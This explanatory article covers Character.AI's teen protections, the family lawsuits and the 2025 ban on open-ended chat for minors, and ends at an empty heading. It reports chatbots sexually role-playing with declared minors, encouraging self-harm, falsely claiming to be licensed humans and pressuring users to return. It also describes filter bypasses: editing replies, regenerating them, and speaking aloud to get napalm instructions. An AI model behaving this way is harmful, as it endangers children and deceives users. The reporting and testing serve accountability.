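# Character.AI's safety changes for teenagers and its 2025 ban on open-ended chat for minors

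## Character.AI, its teenage users and the lawsuits

Character.AI is a website and mobile app on which people talk with chatbots that play fictional or real people, such as a television character, a celebrity or a therapist. Character Technologies, Inc. opened the service to the public in September 2022, and it became popular with teenagers. From October 2024 several families sued, alleging that the chatbots had harmed their children and, in two cases, had contributed to a child's suicide. The company responded to the suits and to pressure from regulators by adding protections for younger users. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company announced in October 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chat, meaning conversation with no set plot, task or end, for users under 18. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy,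 which its chief executive blamed on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026).

### How the service works

Chatbots on the service are called Characters. The company wrote some of them and users wrote many more; according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the total had reportedly passed 100 million by August 2025. To make a Character, a user enters a name, a description and some sample dialogue, then keeps it private or shares it with everyone. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, uses this definition and the conversation so far to produce a reply the Character would be likely to give. Since June 2024, users have also been able to speak with Characters aloud.

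A user who creates a Character supplies only a sketch, and the company's model generates the replies that other users read. This became important in the first family lawsuit. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), the mother alleged that user-made Characters rely primarily on the company's own programming and training data. If she was right, the company could not easily treat a harmful reply as another user's post.

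Character.AI screens users' messages for breaches of its rules and tries to keep harmful material out of the model's replies. This is difficult because romance, violence and menace are common in fiction. The company also had a commercial reason not to filter too heavily. Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, said in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* that a model in its line of business has to be "fun to talk to". He described the company as a consumer entertainment business, unlike other firms that were selling useful assistants.

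Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, noted that some users come for companionship and that the available personas include romantic partners. The conversations look like those on an ordinary messaging app. While the model prepares a reply, an ellipsis appears beside the Character's name, as if someone were typing. Replies may contain stutters and sounds such as "Uhm". The company put a disclaimer in its chats saying that Characters are not real people, but a Character could claim to be human a few lines later.

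### Ages and numbers

The company's terms set the minimum age at 13, or 16 in the European Union, but app stores rated the app as suitable for children of 12 and over until the summer of 2024. Until late 2025 the company relied entirely on the birth date that users entered at sign-up and did not check it. A child of 11 could get in by entering an earlier year, and a 15-year-old could get an adult's account the same way, without any protections the company gave to teenagers' accounts.

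The most widely cited figure for Character.AI's size is about 20 million monthly users. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gave this figure, as did the Kentucky Attorney General, who took it from a website that compiles statistics. The company's own records are a better source. They showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18, according to a court notice by state attorneys general that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes. Accounts with a declared age under 18 were therefore about 9.7% of the total.

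The true share was almost certainly higher than one account in ten. Children under 13 had to give a false birth date to sign up, and older teenagers also had a reason to do so from December 2024, when the company began giving declared minors a more restrictive model. Few adults have a comparable reason to claim to be 15, so most of the errors count minors as adults. The attorneys general drew the same conclusion, writing that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data". Nobody outside the company can work out from these figures how much higher the share was. The figures also count accounts rather than people, so someone who opened three accounts appears three times, and an account abandoned after a day counts as much as one used daily.

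### Who ran the company

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in November 2021. Shazeer served as chief executive and De Freitas as president. Both had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to the first family lawsuit, they wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. In an April 2023 interview quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General, Shazeer similarly said that large companies have concerns about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup can move faster.

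Character.AI's two founders left less than three months before the first lawsuit. On 2 August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google rehired both founders and hired several other key employees. Perella, until then the company's general counsel, became interim chief executive and held the post when the first suits arrived and when the company introduced its first protections for teenagers. Jerry Ruoti headed trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces the rules on content. Karandeep Anand became chief executive in June 2025 and held the post when the company decided to end open-ended chat for minors.

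### Garcia's case in Florida

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had begun using Character.AI in April 2023, at 14, and died by suicide in February 2024.

Garcia's case rested on how the company had built and marketed the service. She alleged that it had made Characters seem human, down to their verbal tics, and had offered them to children. She said her son became dependent on the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He talked mostly with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, which engaged him in romantic and sexual role-play, and one of them asked him to stay faithful to it. Another Character presented itself as a licensed therapist. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project argued that his death was the predictable result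 of months of such manipulation. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which holds makers responsible for defective goods.

In January 2025 the company asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main arguments were that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write, and that Character.AI is not a "product" under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and had only invested in the company and sold it computing services. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

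On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. At this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would add up to a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what the Characters had done to Garcia's son or why he died.

Her ruling on free speech was more hesitant than much of the commentary on it. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, so she could still decide otherwise after seeing evidence. She also accepted part of the company's argument, finding that it could assert its users' First Amendment rights. She allowed the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims to proceed. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional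 distress because she found that the allegations did not amount to the "outrageous conduct" the law requires, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Alphabet was dropped from the case, as Garcia had wished. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had alleged that the model originated there and that Google had supplied the computing infrastructure. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" was enough to support the theory that Google had taken a substantial part in building the service, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

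In June 2025 the company asked for permission to appeal immediately on the question of its users' rights. It warned that the ruling "may affect the ability of millions of Americans" to get information and ideas through AI, as quoted in MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE took a similar view, complaining in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway had denied the motion after "only a cursory analysis" of an argument that had defeated comparable suits against other media for decades. The objection is serious, because courts have long been reluctant to hold a publisher liable for the ideas a book or film gives its audience, and a Character's lines are, on their face, words in a story. Garcia answered that she was suing over design and marketing, and that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to a 14-year-old at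 all hours and ask for his loyalty. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, sided with her, and in its *Litigation Case Study* credited the ruling with showing that the law can treat AI as a product. Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warning that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope".

Several states opened investigations into Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

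### The Texas, Colorado and New York cases

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, using initials to protect their children, who were 17 and 11. Both children were alive. Their parents alleged that Characters had given instructions for self-harm, drawn the children into "hypersexualized interactions" and hinted to one child that killing parents could be acceptable. They called the service "a clear and present danger" and wanted it taken offline. The defendants were the same five as in Florida (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

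The Texas complaint alleges that investigators opened test accounts with a declared age of 13 and still reached sexually explicit conversations, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. If the tests were sound, the service was failing children who gave their real age as well as those who gave a false one.

The company responded publicly within days with new safety features, including a separate language model for teenagers. Perella told Axios that the aim was a platform both "engaging and safe". The parents in the Florida and Texas cases all said they had not known their children were using Character.AI. Ruoti said parental controls were on the way.

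Three more families filed lawsuits in September 2025, two in Colorado on the 15th and one in New York on the 16th. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, alleged that Characters had professed love for her and engaged her in sexual conversations, some of them violent. They also alleged that she had told a Character she intended to end her life. The other two families alleged that the app had exposed their children to sexualised exchanges. Matthew Bergman, whose firm announced the suits in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*, accused Character.AI of having "knowingly designed chatbots to mimic human relationships". In a December 2025 statement to the television programme *60 Minutes*, the company said it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

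Both children who died had used the service before October 2024, when Character.AI announced its first package of protections, and the Texas families sued three days before it announced the second. Their allegations describe the service when teenagers' accounts were almost the same as adults'. Judging whether the later measures would have made a difference requires other evidence.

In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with the families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York (OpenClassActions, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). The terms of Garcia's settlement are confidential. None of the cases went to trial, so no jury weighed the chat logs against the company's account of them, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may find persuasive but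 need not follow. The settlements also did not bind public authorities, and Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state lawsuit against the company on 8 January 2026.

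## Filters, crisis pop-ups and reports to parents, October 2024 to September 2025

Character.AI announced its protections for teenagers in three main blog posts. It published "Community Safety Updates" on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued, and "How Character.AI Prioritizes Teen Safety" on 12 December, three days after the Texas families sued. "Introducing Parental Insights" followed on 25 March 2025. The first post did not mention Garcia's son, but the company linked to it in a message on X offering condolences to his family, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

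Character.AI had planned the December measures before the Texas suit. In November the company published a "roadmap" promising a separate, stricter model for users under 18, as Maggie Harrison Dupré of the technology site Futurism reported in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*. The roadmap gave no firm date, and the second lawsuit may have hurried the release.

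### The under-18 model

In November 2024, before the new model came in, Futurism set an account's age to 16 and found weight-loss Characters through simple keyword searches. One, which already had more than 13,900 chats, encouraged a user at a healthy weight to become dangerously underweight. It recommended at most two-thirds of the calories that US guidelines give as the average for girls of that age. Another suggested eating alone, out of the family's sight. Character.AI's rules already banned content that glorified eating disorders. The company removed some of the Characters that Futurism had flagged but left others online. It said its staff moderated the "hundreds of thousands" of Characters created every day, partly with blocklists and partly in response to users' reports.

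The following month the company moved users who gave their age as under 18 to a separate language model. A spokesperson called it "more conservative" than the adult model, and the company said the limits applied particularly to romantic content, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*.

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks the teenager's message, and the service blocks the message if it breaks the rules. If the message passes, the under-18 model writes a reply, and other classifiers check that reply before the teenager sees it. According to the company's guidelines, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the under-18 model has "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the adult one.

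The company screened users' messages because, it said, users often provoked bad replies on purpose. One way to do this was to edit a Character's reply. The model treated the edited text as part of the conversation, so a teenager could type in a line that the filter would have stopped, and the model would continue from it. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reported that the December release removed this option for minors.

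Users could also get around the filter by asking for a second reply. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a new reply may get through even if the filter blocked the first. In the autumn of 2024, Dupré found that she could often get past a content warning by pressing the button for a new reply, as she reported in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*.

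Minors also lost access to many Characters. In early 2025 Dupré tested accounts with listed ages of 14, 16 and 17 for *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*. None could open Characters from *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, or those imitating celebrities such as Billie Eilish, but an adult account could open them all. The company did not explain the change. Dupré suggested that the company might be limiting its legal liability, since both family lawsuits then under way concerned Characters of this kind.

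The restriction was either incomplete or temporary. In September 2025, ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* reported that researchers using children's accounts had talked with Characters imitating the actor Adam Driver, the singer Olivia Rodrigo and the American football player Patrick Mahomes. Futurism also found several imitations of Garcia's dead son, some of them mocking, that users could find by searching from accounts listed as minors'.

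### Crisis pop-ups, hourly notices and disclaimers

The crisis pop-up directs users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. According to the October 2024 post, it appeared when a user entered "certain phrases related to self-harm or suicide". About a week later, Dupré held 16 conversations with Characters that offered support to people in distress, and told them explicitly that she intended to die. The pop-up appeared three times, in response to only two phrasings, and she could ignore it and carry on. After she contacted the company, more phrases triggered it, but adding one word to a phrase could still prevent it from appearing. The software seems to match strings of words, with little regard to what the user means. Dupré did not give the age on the account she used. In another test in late 2024, Futurism used an account set to age 14, and no pop-up appeared even when the tester plainly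 described current self-harm.

The pop-up seems to have improved by the spring of 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, found that obvious signs of self-harm generally brought up a hotline or another suitable response, but less direct signs often did not. In one conversation from the nonprofit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a tester mentioned hearing voices and not eating. The Character at first expressed concern, then responded enthusiastically to the tester's plan to go camping away from other people.

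ParentsTogether Action found the same limit. When a researcher posing as a 13-year-old tried to describe self-harm in ordinary words, the service blocked the message and offered a helpline, but when she used a slang term, the Character answered "that sounds nice". Teenagers in distress often speak indirectly, so a trigger that depends on wording will miss some of those who most need help.

A second notice suggests a break after an hour-long session but does not end the chat. The company planned to let adults customise the notice and to give minors less control over it. At launch, teenagers could still close it with a click, and the company said it would "eventually" remove that option, according to Axios. Because the notice depends on the length of a session, a teenager who opens the app for 40 minutes five times a day might never see it.

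The company also rewrote its disclaimers. It had told users that everything Characters say is made up. It now tells them that the Character is not a real person and adds, "Treat everything it says as fiction." Characters described as doctors or therapists carried a further warning that they are not licensed professionals, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

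Common Sense Media's testers stopped noticing the warning at the bottom of the chat, and they overlooked a small arrow that opened a second warning until they wrote up their results. A Character called "Autism Therapist" answered a question from ParentsTogether Action's 13-year-old persona by saying it was a real person with years of training. A fixed warning can do little to counter a direct answer like that.

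### Parental Insights

Parental Insights is a weekly email report to a parent. The teenager must turn it on by entering the parent's email address in the account's preferences, and the parent must then accept by email. Each report gives the teenager's average daily time on the website and app, the Characters they talked with most and the time spent with each, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The report does not include the text of the chats. A teenager can ask to remove a parent, but the parent must confirm the removal, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the company's Safety Center.

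The company called the tool "an initial step", and its chief product officer, Erin Teague, said that it "encourages parents to have an open dialogue with their children" (Axios, *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"*, 2025). Its weakness is that it depends on the child to start that dialogue. The parents in the first two lawsuits had not known that their children used the service, and this seems to be common. Robbie Torney told the Senate on behalf of Common Sense Media that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, while only 37% of their parents knew (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). A parent who does not know about the account cannot ask for the reports. The company also did little to bring the tool to teenagers' notice. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers registered their accounts that summer, the sign-up process did not offer it.

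A teenager could also avoid the reports after switching them on. Dupré tested the feature in March 2025 for *Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*, using a decoy account registered to a minor. The parent's email address received a notice when Dupré turned the reports off, but no immediate notice when Dupré signed out and into a new account without them. Opening the new account took little more than a working email address.

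There is a good argument for leaving the chats out of the reports. Dupré accepted that a teenager who uses a Character as a diary or confidant could suffer if a parent read every line, and that in some homes this could be dangerous. But a parent can learn little from a Character's name. In ParentsTogether Action's test, a Character based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey, told a lonely 13-year-old that the two friends who came to her birthday party had come to mock her. A parent would have seen only Eeyore's harmless-sounding name and a number of minutes.

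Parents who accepted the reports also agreed to the company's terms of use, which let it collect minors' chats and train AI on them. Dupré asked whether this amounted to consent on the child's behalf and got no answer.

### Tests of teenagers' accounts after December 2024

Only a test run after 12 December 2024 on a declared minor's account can show how the under-18 model behaves. Common Sense Media's assessment, dated 10 April 2025, partly meets this condition. Its staff worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and used accounts modelled on both teenagers and adults. They tested the service before and after the new measures and saw few meaningful changes, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI companions aren't safe for anyone under 18, states blockbuster report* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. Torney called the new protections "cursory at best".

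The assessment itself is slightly more favourable to the company. Common Sense Media wrote that many sexual prompts from teenagers' accounts were refused, though its testers could still get sexual replies to others. Its most specific finding was that, for some testers, switching from typing to speaking seemed to remove the teenage protections altogether. In one spoken conversation, a Character took part in sexual role-play with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, although the tester had stated that age. In another conversation, the filter blocked a typed request for instructions for making napalm, but the Character gave them when the tester asked aloud. The service transcribed these spoken exchanges into the same chat window, so its text filters could have checked them.

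Common Sense Media did not report how many prompts it tried or what share failed, so its assessment shows that the gaps existed but not how often teenagers would encounter them. It rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised against any use under 18. Character.AI replied, "Our controls aren't perfect — no AI platform's are", according to Creative Collaboration. The company argued that many teenagers used such services in positive ways and that banning a new technology for teenagers "has never been an effective approach". Six months later, it announced a ban on open-ended chat for minors.

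ParentsTogether Action, a family advocacy group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered every account to a minor and gave the 12-year-old's age as 13, the youngest the service allowed. For each child, the researchers chose ten Characters that already had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked with each of the 50 Characters for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then had longer conversations with the 26 that offered ideas unprompted and seemed curious about the user.

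In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

| Type of harm | Replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

That rate does not represent an ordinary teenager's experience. The researchers used a broad definition, under which excessive praise or cuddling with an adult Character could count as grooming. They raised some of the sensitive subjects themselves, and by their own figures they spent nearly nine-tenths of the time with the 26 more inventive Characters. Both organisations also campaign on children's safety and wanted the service limited to adults. However, they published full transcripts, and the worst cases do not depend on the broad definition. A *Star Wars* Character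 advised a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents. Adult Characters carried on sexual role-play with children who had stated their ages.

In several of the transcripts, the filter blocked a message when a romantic scene became explicit, but the scene continued. After one such block, a Character who had said he was 21 urged the 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", though the chat was already private. The filter had removed only one message, so the model still had the earlier conversation to build on.

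Ruoti, the head of trust and safety, replied that the researchers had not consulted the company about their findings, according to Creative Collaboration.

Users had the opposite complaint, that the filters interrupted harmless stories. In June 2025 Anand, the new chief executive, said he wanted to make them "less overbearing". Both complaints could be fair. In ParentsTogether Action's test, the service stopped the 13-year-old persona from typing her own age when a Character asked for it, yet allowed a lot of romance between adults and children. Loosening a classifier lets through more harmful text as well as more harmless text, and tightening it blocks more of both. Reducing both errors requires a classifier that is better at telling the two apart.

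### Dependence and long use

Even an excellent classifier would not have resolved one of the families' main complaints, dependence on Characters. A content filter checks messages and replies for forbidden content, but dependence can grow over weeks from messages that are each acceptable. In one of ParentsTogether Action's conversations, a 14-year-old told a superhero Character, Gwen Stacy, that he was lonely, and the Character promised always to be there for him. He said he no longer needed the other children at school, and the Character later gave him tips on hiding his phone there so that they could talk at lunch. A stricter filter might have caught the tips, but it could hardly have blocked the Character's friendly messages.

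Jill Emanuele, a psychologist who read Futurism's self-harm transcripts, said that another person gets tired or has somewhere else to be, while the chatbot "is available, 24/7, for whatever you need". She worried that a young user would come to depend on it and push other things aside.

The evidence that heavy use causes harm is weaker than the evidence that the filters failed. Common Sense Media cited a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. That may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and the study did not cover Character.AI.

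Some of the pressure to keep talking came from the service's own features, and the company could have removed that pressure without improving any filter. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers stopped replying, many Characters sent notifications or emails asking them to come back. One message said that the Character "was growing impatient". The researchers, all adults, reported feeling some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended. A teenager who took the break suggested by the service's one-hour notice could then receive a message from the Character asking where they were.

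By October 2025 Character.AI was publicly acknowledging the problem. It said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

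## The decision to end open-ended chat for minors, and the promised safety nonprofit

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced in a blog post titled "Taking Bold Steps to Keep Teen Users Safe on Character.AI" that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the same post, the company promised new age checks and an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab. For a year before the announcement, it had tried to make chat safer for teenagers with filters and a stricter model.

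### The four-week phase-out

From the day of the announcement, Character.AI limited accounts registered to minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day. The company told Nolan that the limit would "ramp down" over the following weeks. On 24 November it began cutting minors off, first in the United States and then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. By Tuesday 25 November minors could no longer chat with Characters, according to TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, though the staggered start suggests that some teenagers outside the United States may have kept access a little longer.

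Minors kept their accounts. They could reread old chats, create Characters and make videos with them, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Anand, the chief executive, said in an interview for Mashable's *Character.AI* (2025) that teenagers could also turn old chats into short audio and video stories. He insisted that violent or sexual passages would not carry over into the new material, even those the filters had originally missed, which would require the company to detect them the second time.

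The main replacement for chat was Stories, in which a user picks two or three Characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices that steer the plot. TechRadar's reviewer tried a ready-made story that stopped at fixed points and offered three options each time, a format that gives teenagers little chance to confide in a Character.

In a TechCrunch interview that BusinessGhana reprinted as *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, Anand said the company had spent almost seven months building alternatives to chat. These included a tool for animating pictures, a social feed, and conversations between two Characters that users could watch. He admitted to The Verge that people spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on such features than on chat. The company told teenagers it was "deeply sorry" to remove open-ended chat, which most of them used within its rules.

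Character.AI also offered some help to those losing chat. It asked teenagers, through the online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, how to explain the ban without talking down to them, and gave users time to download their chats, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), a summary of reports by the *Wall Street Journal* and CNBC. It worked with two outside services, Koko and ThroughLine, to direct at-risk users to real-world help. Spokesperson Cassie Lawrence said the company had also given teenagers lists of other online forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

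### Why the company said it was doing this

The company cited regulators' questions about the effects of chat even with perfect content controls. This shifted the concern from what Characters write to the form of the conversation. Under that reasoning, the company had to limit how long teenagers chatted or change the kind of conversation they could have.

Responding to the announcement in the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, social media commentator Matt Navarra said the problem was not "content slips" but chatbots that "mimic real relationships". Nomisha Kurian, who has researched AI safety, told the BBC that the ban would help separate creative play from more personal and emotionally sensitive exchanges.

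However, the company said only that other people had raised the question of whether open-ended chat harms teenagers. Anand likewise told Rachel Metz of Bloomberg that long conversations had unknown effects and that "we don't know whether they're good or bad". He denied to Mashable that the company was responding to any specific safety concern, and in the same interview referred to OpenAI's recent admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. That is a different concern, because an unpredictable reply is a failure of content controls, while the company's stated reason applies even if those controls never fail.

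A month later, Anand told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had felt compelled to step in after seeing teenagers use Characters for hours at a time or drift towards restricted topics, according to Newser's summary. "This wasn't a very hard decision," he said. This explanation is hard to reconcile with his earlier denial.

If Character.AI had monitored teenagers' open-ended chats, it had records of how long they stayed and how often they ran into the filters. It published none of these records when it announced the ban. In *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, Maggie Harrison Dupré pointed out that the company cited no internal safety research. It could have published simple figures, such as the share of minors who chatted for more than two hours a day, or how often heavy users triggered the crisis pop-up compared with light users. These could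 not have proved that long chats cause harm, but they would have given outsiders some idea of the size of the problem.

There is a reasonable case for acting without such proof. Teenagers can find other entertainment, and the company could restore chat if later research found it harmless, but a death cannot be undone. This reasoning may also apply to adults. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represented several of the families, said the ban left in place the design features that foster emotional dependence, "not just for children, but also for people over 18". The usual reply is that adults are entitled to take risks from which society protects children, which is a good answer for most adults but a weaker one for those who are already dependent.

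Anand's view had changed quickly. In August he told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, and that its disclaimers were clear enough to stop users from mistaking a Character for a real companion. In October he told TechCrunch that he wanted the same daughter to grow up "in a very safe environment with AI". The company did not point to any research from those two months that might have changed his mind, but outside pressure had grown.

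### The political pressure of autumn 2025

In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about their failures to protect children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, affect children. The three families in Colorado and New York sued the same month.

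In October, California passed Senate Bill 243, the first state law on companion chatbots. The law requires companies to make clear to users they are talking to an AI, and holds companies responsible if their chatbots do not meet its safety standards. Companies must also send the state data on how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts, which the health department will use to recommend further policy, according to the California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025). On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a federal bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

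None of this yet required Character.AI to end open-ended chat for teenagers. The Commission was gathering information, California had regulated companion chatbots without banning them for minors, and Congress had not passed the senators' bill. The bill alone could not have prompted the decision, since Anand was already describing the ban to Metz on the day the senators announced it, but the company may well have expected such a bill. Anand told Metz that the company would eventually have made the change anyway.

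The company acknowledged the regulators' questions but, as Dupré noted, did not mention the lawsuits in its post. Anand declined to discuss them with the *New York Times*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) found the timing suggestive. In May, Judge Conway had let Garcia pursue the claim that the app was a defective product. If a company keeps offering a design to children after families have blamed that design for two deaths, the next family to sue has a stronger case. The ban would reduce that legal risk even if it did not help teenagers.

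Still, the same decision can protect a company from lawsuits and protect children, and nothing Character.AI has published shows which mattered more. The ban also hurt the company, though probably less than it would have a year earlier, since Anand told The Verge that the number of declared minors had shrunk after the company began restricting teenagers' accounts.

### Praise, and complaints that it came late

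Most child safety groups welcomed the ban while criticising the company. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, told the BBC that the company should have built in protections from the start. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of a British girl who died by suicide after seeing suicide material online, said it had taken "sustained pressure from the media and politicians" to get this far. Jain called the ban a "good first step" but also a familiar tactic, in which technology companies launch a product worldwide and make small changes only after it has harmed young people.

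The criticism that the ban came late is hard to answer. Character.AI was open to 13-year-olds from 2022, and the concern that a child might grow too attached to a Character was central to Garcia's lawsuit a year before the ban. As recently as April 2025, the company rejected Common Sense Media's advice to keep minors off the service. Anand told the BBC that safety was "a moving target" and that the company had always pursued it aggressively. Character.AI was, however, now going further than larger rivals such as OpenAI, which still let teenagers have open-ended conversations. Anand told TechCrunch he hoped the ban would set a standard for the industry.

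Campaigners doubted that a voluntary step would be enough. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the announcement "promising" in the group's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025). But he said that Instagram and other large companies had made similar pledges under pressure and had usually failed to keep them. The National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025) dismissed voluntary action as "a Band-Aid". Both groups wanted a law that would bind every company, partly because a teenager who loses chat on one app can open another.

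Anand had made the same point about his own users, telling The Verge that when the company restricted teenagers' accounts earlier in the year, "those users went into other platforms, which are not as safe". He gave no figures. A company usually cannot see where its former users go, and some of the missing teenagers may have stayed on Character.AI with a false birth date. The concern is still reasonable, because more than 70% of teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey that Metz cited had used AI companions, so many would have known where else to look. Asked about the teenagers who would leave this time, Anand said he hoped that better games, videos and stories would bring them back.

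### Teenagers who lost a companion

Some supporters of the ban worried about how the chats would end. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that children who lost a Character might feel "like their best friend just died". She said that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with the abrupt loss of a chatbot. KQED reported that Garcia's son became despondent when she took away his phone as a punishment, and that she later saw his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. A single death cannot show how common the danger is, but Halpern wanted parents to watch their children closely for a few weeks.

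Halpern asked California's health department to warn parents. The department published a notice on 24 November, the day before the deadline and nearly four weeks after the limits on teenagers began. It advised families to talk about the change and listed free counselling services and a crisis line. It said experts were still assessing how the ban might affect young people's mental health.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that the limits were better than a sudden stop, but the company should have weaned teenagers off more slowly. He also wanted the company to connect distressed users with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence. Lawrence replied that the company had announced the change in its app, on its website and blog, and in user forums to give people time to adjust.

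Torney's request for a slower ending could be consistent with his organisation's statement in April that no minor should use the service, since the company could have closed chat to new teenage users at once and given existing ones longer to stop. A single daily limit was also a crude way to taper. Someone who chatted for five hours a day had to cut down by more than half overnight, while someone who chatted for half an hour would not have been affected until the limit fell below that.

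Many teenagers objected to the ban. "I cried over it for days," one wrote on Reddit, according to Newser. Olga Lopez, 13, said she was "losing the memories I had with these bots". She could still read her old chats but not continue them. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were not available. In *More than a Chatbot*, Bryant (2025) wrote that she and other students on ConnectSafely's youth council had expected grief, confusion and anger.

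Opponents' best argument was that the company took chat away from all teenagers without showing how many it had hurt. The company had partly conceded this point. It said most teenagers had used chat creatively and within the rules, and that it did not know whether long conversations were good or bad for them. Defenders of the ban can reply that nobody could reliably identify the vulnerable teenagers in advance, and that the filters and pop-ups had missed some of the clearest cases. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told the *Journal* that a teenager who found it hard to log off had nothing wrong with them: "It means the tech worked exactly as designed." TechCrunch reported that some teenagers on Reddit were disappointed but thought the company was right.

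Anand told Mashable that teenagers came to Character.AI "to role-play" and "to get entertained". If so, Stories and videos might satisfy most of them. But the teenagers who described losing a friend had come for friendship or found it there, and choosing among three plot turns does not replace it.

Reddit posts and newspaper interviews attract people with strong feelings, so they cannot show how the typical teenager took the change. The traffic figures from that week do not help much either. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* cited an estimate of about 184 million monthly visits to the website, but it includes adults and covers a period before the cutoff could have had much effect. To find out whether the ban helped, researchers would need to follow teenagers who lost access to open-ended chat and record how they felt and which apps they used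 next.

### The AI Safety Lab

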